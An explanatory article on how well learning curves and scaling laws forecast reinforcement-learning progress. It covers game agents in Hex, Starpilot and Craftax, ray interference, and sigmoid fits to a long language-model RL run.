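# How far learning curves can predict progress in reinforcement learning, and why new methods are harder to forecast

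## Learning curves and what they are used to predict

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it try actions and rewarding some of them, which makes the system more likely to repeat those actions. RL first became famous through programs that play board games and video games. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it has also been a standard way to improve how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, reason through mathematics and code. The training is expensive, and the people who pay for it watch the learning curve, a graph of the system's performance against the time, data or computing power spent so far. They want to use it to predict whether performance will keep improving and at what level it will stop. A better training method starts a new curve, and its arrival is harder to predict.

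Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, begins the history of learning curves with Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured in 1885 how people forget memorised material. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time a factory's total output doubled. Over the last decade researchers have found that the errors of neural networks also shrink in a fairly orderly way as the data, the network and the computation grow.

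### One maths problem, sixteen attempts

Suppose a language model receives a maths problem and writes sixteen solutions. It picks each word partly at random, so the solutions differ. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If four solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words in the four correct solutions slightly more likely and the words in the twelve wrong ones slightly less likely. The updated model attempts other problems, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

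The model is never shown a worked solution and can only build on its own successes. Verma (2026) stresses in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that the algorithm therefore has nothing to adjust when all sixteen attempts are right or all sixteen are wrong, because every attempt's score equals the group's average. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time produces such a group about once in a hundred tries. At a success rate of 1 percent or 99 percent, about 85 groups in a hundred are useless.

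The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, which in this example is the language model with its current weights. The *base model* is the language model before RL training. The *recipe* is the full set of choices for a run: the algorithm, the problems, the number of attempts per update, and even the numerical precision. A *new method* is a change to the recipe that was absent from the runs used to produce a given curve. *RL compute* is the computation spent on RL training, which researchers measure in GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour) or floating-point operations (FLOPs).

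A real run differs mainly in scale. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 problems per update with sixteen attempts at each, or 768 solutions. Their standard run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate solutions and 16 to update the weights. To plot the learning curve, they held back 1,000 problems from the training data. After every 100 updates, they had the model attempt each of these problems sixteen times and recorded the share of correct attempts. A set of problems that comes from the same source as the training problems but is never trained on is called a *held-out validation set*. A model's *pass@1* is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, and its *pass@N* is the share it solves at least once in N attempts.

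### One run, or a formula across many

The term "learning curve" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Novikov distinguishes three kinds of curve, which plot quality against the number of training examples, the number of training steps, or the resources committed (model size, data, computation). A claim that "the curve is exponential" therefore has no definite meaning unless the horizontal axis is specified.

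A learning curve follows a single run as it proceeds, while a *scaling law* is a formula fitted to results at several sizes or budgets and then used to predict results at larger ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a researcher fits the formula to many small runs and forecasts the result of a much larger run before starting it. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists what someone planning the large run wants to know, which is the best performance achievable within the budget, how to split the budget between a bigger model and more data, and which settings to use for the training algorithm.

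The two ideas have partly merged in work on language models. Khatri and colleagues fit a formula to the early part of one long run and use it to predict the later part, keeping the model and training data fixed. Zheng and colleagues train separate game-playing agents at each of several compute budgets, and let the network size and settings change with the budget. Both groups speak of scaling, and both *extrapolate*, meaning that they use a curve beyond the range of compute they fitted it to. But success at one kind of extrapolation is not automatically evidence about the other.

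### Three common shapes

Most forecasts in this field assume that the learning curve has one of three shapes. The table gives rounded pass rates, in percent, for three hypothetical runs that start from the same point.

| Compute (arbitrary units) | Power law | Log-linear | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 37 | 29 | 23 |
| 4 | 49 | 37 | 30 |
| 8 | 58 | 45 | 45 |
| 16 | 65 | 53 | 60 |
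| 32 | 70 | 61 | 67 |
| 64 | 74 | 69 | 69 |
| 128 | 76 | 77 | 70 |

Under the power law, each doubling of compute closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to a ceiling (here a quarter of the distance to 85), so the biggest gains come first. Under the log-linear law, each doubling adds the same amount, here 8 points. This law has no ceiling, so it cannot hold indefinitely for a pass rate, because ten doublings would take this run to 101 percent. The sigmoid is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Gains per doubling are small at first, then large, then small again as the curve approaches its ceiling, here 70.

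The power law comes from *pretraining*, the earlier stage, when a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Researchers measure progress there by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is compute (or data, or model size), L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes, and α determines how quickly the loss approaches L∞ as C grows. In language-model experiments, α tends to be small. If α is 0.05, for example, doubling the compute removes about 3 percent of the loss above L∞, and halving that excess takes roughly a million times as much compute. The law is still useful because the loss can fall very regularly even when it falls slowly.

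Choosing among the shapes is hard because different curves can fit the same measurements. If a forecaster measured the imaginary runs only at 1, 8 and 64 units, the log-linear run and the sigmoid run would give identical figures (21, 45 and 69), but the two formulas' predictions for the next doubling would differ by 7 points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real RL runs on a language model, where both laws often fitted the data almost equally well and diverged only when extrapolated. The paper also notes that the flat top of a sigmoid typically appears late, beyond the budgets of most people who train with RL. A power law can also mislead by missing the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of their longest run, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, whereas a sigmoid fitted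 to the same points put the ceiling at about 0.65, close to where the run levelled off.

Novikov gives a reason not to infer causes from the shape of a learning curve. A learner that masters each kind of situation the first time it comes up can produce different curves, depending on how common each situation is. If all situations are equally common, the share still unmastered falls exponentially. If a few are common and there is a long tail of rare ones, the same learner produces a power law. Scoring also affects the shape, since a pass/fail mark with an arbitrary cut-off can turn steady exponential improvement into an S-curve.

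### Why reward curves are harder to read than loss curves

In RL, a model trains on its own attempts, so the training data change whenever the policy changes, whereas pretraining text stays the same whatever the model does. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that scaling laws from pretraining carry over to RL. As the sixteen-attempt example shows, the number of problems that can still change the weights depends on how far training has progressed, because hard problems yield groups that are all wrong early in a run and easy ones yield groups that are all right later.

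Rewards are also a cruder measure than loss, which has a clear meaning in information theory. Designers of RL environments often set rewards by rule of thumb, and the average reward need not rise smoothly even while the agent steadily improves. It is also noisy enough that two runs that differ only in their random seed can look different. A pass rate is bounded between 0 and 100 percent, which compresses the curve near both limits. The reward may also measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's accuracy on exact answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

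Some runs get worse partway through training. Khatri and colleagues cut off solutions that exceeded a length limit, and found that when 10 to 15 percent of solutions hit the limit, performance typically began to degrade and did not recover unless someone intervened. A formula fitted to the earlier part of such a run has no term for this decline. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested many forecasting methods on logged runs. The best skill score was 0.66 on loss curves and 0.43 on reward curves, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than repeating the last value. The paper found no method that reliably identified failing runs in advance.

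### The price of the next doubling, and what a flat curve can mean

The practical question is usually whether the next doubling of compute is worth its cost. Doubling a run takes as much compute as it has already used, so a run that has used 50,000 GPU-hours needs another 50,000. In the table, going from 16 units to 32 adds 7 points on the sigmoid, while going from 32 to 64 uses twice as much additional compute and adds only 2. On the log-linear curve, each step adds 8. A lot of money can therefore depend on whether a slight flattening is noise or the start of a plateau.

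A *ceiling* is the level that a fitted curve approaches as compute grows without limit. A *plateau* is an observed stretch of training with little or no gain. Reaching the ceiling is one of at least four possible explanations for a plateau.

A learning curve can flatten because the model has nearly reached the maximum reward for the task. Verma trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3. A plateau at that level doesn't show whether the model could learn something harder.

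A learning curve can flatten because the training recipe has stopped working, even when a different recipe could still make progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small language model on a family of programming puzzles that it could not solve even in 128 attempts each. The model first received partial credit for every test a program passed. That reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct, but a different recipe could solve the puzzles. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes an extreme version, in which the base model never succeeds and the reward stays at zero. Several more elaborate algorithms failed to help on that task, but adding easier problems to the training set helped without any change to the algorithm.

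A training run can fail because its setup is broken. Verma's first Countdown run made no progress because the length limit cut off every solution before its end, so none could score properly. A later run with the same model and puzzle succeeded with a longer limit.

A run whose learning curve is flat may only be in a pause. After the partial-credit stage, Sun and colleagues switched to a reward for fully correct programs only. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100 percent. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such jumps. Under this theory, the curve rises steadily if the training problems increase gradually in difficulty, because progress at each level makes the next one learnable, but large gaps in difficulty can keep the curve flat for a long time before it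 jumps. In 1899, William Bryan and Noble Harter found similar pauses in student telegraphers, who showed no outward improvement for stretches while they were moving from reading letters to reading words, and from words to phrases.

These cases can be very hard to tell apart during a run. Verma waited through 156 steps of zero reward on a task the model could not do, and should have stopped much sooner. But applying that lesson to the experiment by Sun and colleagues would have ended it about 300 steps before the jump. Verma also nearly made the opposite mistake, deciding to kill a run on competition mathematics in which 70 percent of steps showed no reward, although the model was learning steadily on the remaining steps. Records other than the curve can help. If most groups of attempts are now entirely right, the task is probably close to finished. If most are entirely wrong, the task is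 too hard for the current policy or something is broken. But a high share of entirely wrong groups is about as consistent with a pause as with a dead end.

### Four forecasting questions

"Can progress in RL be predicted?" runs together at least four questions, which call for different evidence.

1. **How will this run continue?** The evidence is the run's own early curve, together with its settings and perhaps the records of similar runs. The forecast is for a particular stretch of training, such as the second half.
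2. **Where does this recipe level off?** This asks for a ceiling, which may lie far beyond any compute yet spent. Someone could predict the next thousand steps well and still get the ceiling badly wrong, as the log-linear and sigmoid columns of the table illustrate.
3. **Which new method will work?** Here there is no curve to extend, since by definition the method was not part of the runs behind it. A forecaster has to judge from a description of the idea, from small trials, or from experience with related ideas.
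4. **How fast do methods improve overall?** This concerns the field as a whole: how much less compute a given result needs each year, say, as better recipes replace older ones. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which, and in principle the pace of improvement might be predictable in the same way even if individual discoveries are not.

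## Game-playing agents: Hex, Starpilot and Craftax

Researchers were forecasting RL in games several years before anyone fitted sigmoids to the training of language models. Games take little compute to simulate and have definite results, and programs that play perfectly already exist for a few of them, so forecasters can quickly check their predictions. Most of these forecasts concern how well a recipe will do with ten or a hundred times the compute. Their success has depended heavily on how performance is measured, because the same agents can improve along a straight line on one scale and in irregular bursts on another.

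### Hex: from small boards to large ones

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained agents to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same at every board size, so increasing the size, in this study from 3×3 to 9×9, makes the game harder in regular steps. The agents learned with AlphaZero, an algorithm that needs no human games. A neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves the suggestions, and the network learns from games it plays against itself using that search. The study covered about 200 networks, from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and used only about 600 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards.

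An agent's results in a two-player game depend on its opponent, so Jones rated the agents with the Elo system from chess. Elo gives every player a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a player who is D points ahead wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games, which is about 64 percent for a 100-point lead and 91 percent for a 400-point lead. The zero point is arbitrary, and Jones set it at perfect play, which the existing program MoHex can achieve on boards up to 9×9.

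For each amount of training compute, Jones took the best rating any agent reached. The resulting line, the compute frontier, has the same shape on every board. It is flat while the agents play more or less at random, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then goes flat again at perfect play. In the rising section, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. According to the fitted formula, perfect play needs about 10¹¹ FLOPs on the 3×3 board and a little over 10¹⁶ on the 9×9.

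This regularity let Jones forecast results on larger boards from smaller ones. Jones refitted the formula on the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions with the frontiers measured on the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially with each board added to the fit. A fit that stopped at 6×6 would have been predicting results for 9×9 Hex, which takes about 340 times as much compute to master. Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier studies of RL scaling, including this one, for not validating the predictions of their laws. That seems a little harsh, since the larger boards were a real test, although Jones already had all the data. The Hex experiments did not test whether a frontier measured at low compute predicts performance on the same game at much higher compute.

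Hex was also unusually easy to forecast because its ceiling was known in advance and didn't have to be estimated from the curve. Each network followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off at its own plateau, but the frontier kept rising because larger networks overtook smaller ones. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, as if an agent had hit on a key insight. He found no such jump, but warned that the smoothness could be peculiar to a game with such simple rules. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) supports this warning. It reports that Elo grew in the same way in Connect Four and Pentago, but it also finds inverse scaling in Checkers and Oware, where larger networks can play worse, and attributes this to the rules of those games.

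### Why the score is a poor thing to extrapolate

Most RL tasks have no opponent, so researchers report the mean episode return, an agent's average total reward per game. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooter, to explain why this number can be hard to forecast. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but an agent that can do this needs little more skill to average 15 or 20. The learning curve therefore steepens in the middle, because of the game's scoring much more than the learning algorithm.

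Their remedy was to measure performance in units of compute. An agent's *intrinsic performance* is the least compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same return. Suppose the least compute needed to average 15 points in Starpilot is 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Every agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, even if its training used ten times as much compute. When intrinsic performance is plotted against training compute, the most compute-efficient agents lie on a straight line by definition, and the bumps in the scoring disappear.

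The remaining pattern is simple. If N is the number of parameters in the network, E the number of steps the agent takes in the game, and I its intrinsic performance, then approximately

I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

where β, a, b, N₀ and E₀ are constants fitted for each game. A small network holds performance down through the first term and too little experience through the second, so the formula shows how to divide a budget between them. In Starpilot and two similar games, the best network size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.40 to 0.65. The formula also gives the learning curve of a network larger than any in the experiment. On the hard version of Starpilot, an infinitely wide network would match the final performance of the largest real one after about half as many steps.

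But intrinsic performance cannot forecast a score that no agent has yet reached. It converts scores to compute using results from trained agents, so it covers scores only up to the best one so far. To predict the score an agent would reach with 10¹⁸ FLOPs, a forecaster would need to know which score takes 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach, and that is unknown until someone trains the agent. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that forecasting new levels of performance requires what they call a natural performance metric, a measure that happens to change smoothly with compute.

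They found two such measures of performance. In CoinRun, where the agent either reaches a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about −0.40 on the easy levels. At that rate, an agent that fails on 10 percent of levels would fail on about 4 percent after ten times the compute. In a one-on-one version of the battle game Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo worked well except among the strongest agents. The researchers suspected that their family of networks could not exceed a certain rating in that game. They tried two formulas with a ceiling but had too few strong agents to choose between them.

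### A tournament for a game with one player

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the problem in October 2026 with a rating that can be extrapolated. They trained agents on Starpilot and Craftax. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues designed Craftax, a survival game, to be hard for existing methods (*Craftax*, 2024). The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights through nine floors, which are generated anew for each game. The game has 65 achievements, worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 226. One of the designers, who knew the rules well and could pause at will, needed about five hours of play to complete all of them in a single game for the first time.

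The learning algorithm was A2C (advantage actor-critic), which dates from 2016. One output of the network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than the critic estimated.

To compute Elo scores for a game without opponents, the researchers devised a tournament on 1,024 reserved instances of each game. Every finished agent played all of them, as did a policy that acts at random. In each pairwise comparison, the agent with the higher return on an instance wins it, and equal returns count as half a win each. The win rates across all pairs determine the Elo scores, with the random policy set at zero. A win counts the same whether the margin is 1 point or 50, so an agent that finds a large source of reward does not get a disproportionately high score.

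They also took care that every budget got a fair trial, since a badly tuned large run would bend the curve for no interesting reason. First they searched for the best batch size (the amount of experience in each update) and learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) at budgets up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and fitted formulas for how these settings should change with compute. Then, at five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, they trained networks of several sizes, ten times each with different random seeds. At each budget they drew a parabola through the Elo scores as a function of network size and took its peak as the best attainable performance. The five peaks lay close to a straight line in each game:

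Elo = d · log₁₀(C) + a

Here C is training compute in FLOPs and d is the gain from a tenfold increase in C. The fit gave d = 240.97 and a = −3186 for Starpilot, and d = 223.86 and a = −1987 for Craftax.

### The forecasts at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs

The largest Craftax run used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit. The logarithm of 10¹⁹ is 19, so the predicted rating is 223.86 × 19 − 1987, or about 2,266. The agent's measured rating was 2,186, about 80 points lower. By the Elo formula, an agent with the predicted rating would beat the real one in about 61 percent of games. An exact forecast would give 50 percent, and Zheng and colleagues report the difference of 11 percentage points as the error in win rate.

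| Game and compute | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo | Error in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10¹⁸ | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 |
| Starpilot, 10¹⁹ | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 |

These forecasts are good by the standards of RL. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, one was a little high and the other a little low, as one would expect from noise. The Craftax results at this budget show some of that noise. A network within 3 percent of the best size scored 25 points below the best rating, which is too large a gap to plausibly come from the difference in size.

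At 10¹⁹ FLOPs both forecasts were too optimistic, by almost the same amount. The shortfall looks larger in terms of compute, since the Craftax run's rating of 2,186 is what the formula predicts for about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, less than half the run's budget. Measured ratings in Craftax rose by only 98 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹, against a predicted 224. That might be the start of a plateau, or it might be due to the settings. The 10¹⁸ rating is the best from ten network sizes, whereas the researchers had enough compute to try only one size at 10¹⁹ and had to rely on their formulas for the rest. One budget in each game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because no opponent could do better than tie with an agent that earned the maximum on every test instance.

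Mean episode return was much harder to predict for the same agents. In Starpilot, a straight line fitted the returns well up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs but extrapolated poorly beyond that. In Craftax, the line fitted poorly even on the data used to draw it, and it missed the result at 10¹⁸ FLOPs by a wide margin. Someone forecasting from returns alone would probably have concluded that progress in Craftax was unpredictable.

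Using Elo improves the forecast, but the ratings have no meaning outside their tournament. A reader cannot tell from a rating of 2,186 how many achievements the agent completes or whether it ever leaves the first dungeon. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are less useful where the reward itself matters, as it would for most practical purposes. Their method can predict fairly well that a larger agent will beat a smaller one three times in four, but it does not predict the larger agent's score.

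### An old algorithm and a new record

The 10¹⁹ run earned 54.0 percent of the maximum reward in Craftax. The best published result until then was 20.6 percent, from Gautier Hamon's *transformerXL_PPO_JAX* (2024), which combined a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with the PPO algorithm. The new agent used A2C, which is older and simpler than PPO, but it trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent. A person playing five steps a second would need about 850 years to see 135 billion frames. Zheng and colleagues were trying to make the best use of compute and accepted that their agent would use experience inefficiently.

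The record also changes how to read an earlier plateau. Matthews and colleagues had trained a PPO agent with memory on Craftax for 1 billion steps, and its curve was still rising at the end. They then trained the same kind of agent for 10 billion steps and gained almost nothing. It still did not reach the gnomish mines, the floor below the first dungeon. The longer run also rose late, at about the same score, so they attributed both rises to the learning-rate schedule, which gradually shrinks the updates towards the planned end of a run. This can briefly lift performance whatever the run's length, so a late rise, like a plateau, can mislead about what more training would achieve.

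The DeepMind agent was also an actor-critic with memory, but it got much further on Craftax than the agent in that experiment. The two results do not contradict each other, because the DeepMind agent used a different network and batch size, and its settings were chosen for its budget. The earlier plateau was found with one recipe at one network size, so it did not show the limit of this family of algorithms. Whether the later success counts as more compute or as a new method depends on how much of the recipe a forecaster holds fixed. Zheng and colleagues included the rules for changing the network and its settings in their recipe from the start.

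### When the smaller network wins

In Craftax, the best network size switched back and forth between about 3 × 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ FLOPs, below the range of the Elo fit. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, fell behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵. Researchers usually expect the best network size only to grow with compute.

Zheng and colleagues think the layout of the game is responsible. On most floors, the player has to defeat at least eight enemies before the way down opens. On the surface, where the game begins, the way into the dungeon is already open, but it lies inside a mountain, surrounded by stone. Fighting is easier to learn than finding the entrance, so agents learn to fight first. Later they discover that they can earn more points in the dungeon, and they stop fighting while they learn to reach it. Fighting still earns points at that stage but is no longer necessary.

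An agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a bigger network to hold both. The smaller network uses less compute per frame, so it can train on more frames with the same total compute, and for a while this helps more than extra capacity. This explanation is a conjecture, but the records of individual achievements support it. Up to 10¹⁴ FLOPs, agents of either size rarely entered the dungeon, and by 3 × 10¹⁴ they were entering it and avoiding fights. Matthews and colleagues had seen something similar with PPO, where their best agent got worse at defeating zombies during training because it was spending its time underground and zombies live only on the surface.

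This stretch can't be predicted from the overall trend, which is a problem for forecasting. The DeepMind researchers left out the 10¹⁴ budget when they fitted their Craftax formulas for batch size and learning rate, because they had seen the pattern break there. That was reasonable, but they could do it only because they had results from larger budgets. Someone whose experiments stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs would have had good evidence for the false conclusion that smaller networks were the better choice for larger budgets.

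### Ray interference

The way one skill suppresses another resembles an effect that *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described in simpler problems. The effect requires the parts of a task to compete for the same network, so that improving at one part makes the agent worse at another. It also requires the agent to learn faster about the things it already does well. This second condition is common in RL because an agent learns little about rewards it rarely sees, such as those in a dungeon it almost never reaches.

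The paper works out the smallest case exactly. An agent faces two situations, each with two possible actions of which one is correct, and a parameter shared between the situations pushes it towards the same action in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be its chances of acting correctly in each. With very small updates, J₁ changes at the rate

J₁(1 − J₁) × [2J₁(1 − J₁) − J₂(1 − J₂)]

and the formula for J₂ is the same with the subscripts exchanged. Suppose J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.02. Then J₁ rises at a rate of 0.120 while J₂ falls at a rate of 0.004, so the agent is getting worse at its weaker skill. Now suppose J₁ has reached 0.98 and J₂ is still at 0.02. The first skill has almost nothing left to gain, the second has hardly begun, and the two together improve about 150 times more slowly than before.

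Total reward levels off temporarily at about half the maximum, which looks like a ceiling on a graph. J₂ is still rising slowly, and it grows faster the higher it gets, so total reward eventually starts rising again and reaches the maximum without any change to the algorithm, network or task. If a teacher supplied the correct action every time, the plateau would not occur, even though the two situations would still compete for the shared parameter.

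The pattern repeats when there are more parts to learn. In simulations with eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, with each plateau exponentially longer than the one before. A forecaster who fitted a curve that ended on one of these plateaus would predict far too low a ceiling, and the length of the previous plateau would be a poor guide to the length of the current one. Averaging across runs makes the plateaus harder to see, because they occur at different times in different runs and the mean can look smooth. Schaul and colleagues recommend looking at single runs and, where possible, plotting the parts of the task separately. If one skill stalls while another improves, then starts improving once the other has been learned, ray interference is the likely cause.

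It is unclear how often this happens in large systems. The exact results concern toy problems, and the authors only suspect that the same effect causes plateaus in Atari games. They also note that many deep RL agents show no plateaus, perhaps because standard engineering tricks happen to reduce the interference. On some games, a long plateau ended only when someone introduced a new method.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the odd stretch in Craftax that there may be no single scaling law for all RL environments. If the shape of a curve depends on how a game's rewards interact with the way an algorithm learns, a different algorithm may also scale differently on the same game. They tested only one algorithm on two games, so it is unclear how common such cases are. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* reports successful extrapolation on simulated control tasks for three algorithms from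 another family, which learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, so smooth scaling is not limited to A2C. To forecast results on a new game, researchers still have to run small experiments on that game with the algorithm they intend to use, and hope that the small budgets are already past any stretch like the one in Craftax.

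## A 100,000 GPU-hour training run predicted from its first half

Researchers who train large language models can rarely repeat a run at a series of budgets, as Zheng and colleagues did for Craftax, because a single serious run may take tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried instead to predict the end of a run from its beginning. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train one model with 8 billion parameters to solve maths problems. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 80 GPUs for about 52 days. DeepSeek used the same number of GPU-hours, on older chips, to train its reasoning model R1-Zero with RL.

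Each point on the learning curves is an average over 16,000 attempts at held-out problems. Luck typically moves such an average by less than half a percentage point, so the curves are much less noisy than the rewards recorded during training.

### The sigmoid law and how to fit it

The formula they fitted gives the pass rate R after C GPU-hours of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

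R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling, so A − R₀ is the total gain the run would make with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain. B determines how steeply the curve climbs through its middle. Raising A raises the pass rate the run eventually approaches, while B and C_mid only change how soon it approaches that rate.

B is easier to interpret if the formula is rearranged:

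(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. With B = 1.7, each doubling of compute multiplies this ratio by about 3.2. A run at C_mid has made half of its eventual gain, and doubling its compute from there brings it to about 76%.

Estimating A, B and C_mid all at once is difficult, so Khatri and colleagues searched a grid of 71 values of A between 0.450 and 0.800 and 100 values of C_mid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. They found the best B for each pair and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. They left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly the first pass through the training problems, because the pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line there and only later follows the sigmoid. This cut-off matters little for stable runs. On the longest run, fits ending at 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645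 whether they started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000.

They also trained the same recipe three times to see how much of a difference between recipes could be due to luck. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. This figure is rough because it comes from only three runs, all with a smaller batch than the longest run.

### The forecast from 50,000 GPU-hours

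For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run and extrapolated it to 100,000. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909, and pass rates in the second half stayed close to the predicted curve. A second test used Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each word. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of that run matched the results up to 45,000. Several runs of 16,000 GPU-hours also followed curves fitted to their first 8,000.

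These forecasts were accurate, but they began after most of the improvement had happened. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the longest run had reached 4.6 times C_mid. According to its fitted formula, it had made 93 percent of its eventual gain, and the second half would bring that to about 98 percent. If the model started from a pass rate of 0.25 (a figure invented for illustration), the predicted improvement over the last 50,000 GPU-hours was about 0.019, so a forecast of no improvement would have missed by roughly the margin of error. The Scout test was slightly harder, because that run had made about 90 percent of its eventual gain when the forecast began. The long run is still good evidence that the flattening was more than a brief pause, since another 50,000 GPU-hours brought no second rise.

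A ceiling is much harder to estimate while a run's scores are still rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its data were sufficient to determine the sigmoid at only one model size, 20 million parameters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of 200 updates, and for two benchmarks the fitted ceiling was 1.000, the highest value they allowed. The same scores from one run on a coding benchmark gave a ceiling of 0.485 when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in updates.

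Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) got steadier results from long theorem-proving runs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their fitted ceiling changed by only about 1.1 percent when they left out either the last part of the data or a random half. They still treat such fits as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

### Why a power law overshot

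For a pass rate, the power law has the form R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues got a misleading ceiling of 1.0 from it when they started the fit at 1,500 GPU-hours, and starting at 5,000 lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late data alone, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid could not have returned a ceiling of 1.0 because its search grid stopped at 0.8, but its best fit was well inside that grid.

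Late in a run the two formulas agree. If x stands for (C_mid/C)^B, the sigmoid multiplies the total gain by 1/(1 + x). When x is small, 1/(1 + x) is close to 1 − x, and the sigmoid becomes

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) · C_mid^B / C^B

This is a power law with D = (A − R₀) · C_mid^B. With B = 1.7, 8.7 percent of the gain remains at 4 times C_mid under the sigmoid, and 9.5 percent under the approximation. At C_mid, half the gain remains under the sigmoid and all of it under the approximation. Before C_mid, the approximation gives a pass rate below the starting one.

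A power law has no slow start, so fitting one to the early part of a run shifts its other parameters, including the estimated ceiling. Khatri and colleagues preferred the sigmoid because forecasters want to use this early data. A log-linear law may fit just as well on a run that is still far from its ceiling.

### When another doubling is no longer worth it

A fitted curve can help a team decide when to stop. Suppose a run has B = 1.7 and A = 0.645, as in the longest run, and starts from the same invented R₀ of 0.25. Its total possible gain is 0.395, and the share of that gain remaining after C GPU-hours is 1 / (1 + (C/C_mid)^B).

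| Compute so far | Share of the gain still to come | Added to the pass rate by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| C_mid | 50% | 0.105 |
| 2 × C_mid | 23.5% | 0.059 |
| 4 × C_mid | 8.7% | 0.023 |
| 8 × C_mid | 2.8% | 0.008 |
| 16 × C_mid | 0.9% | 0.002 |

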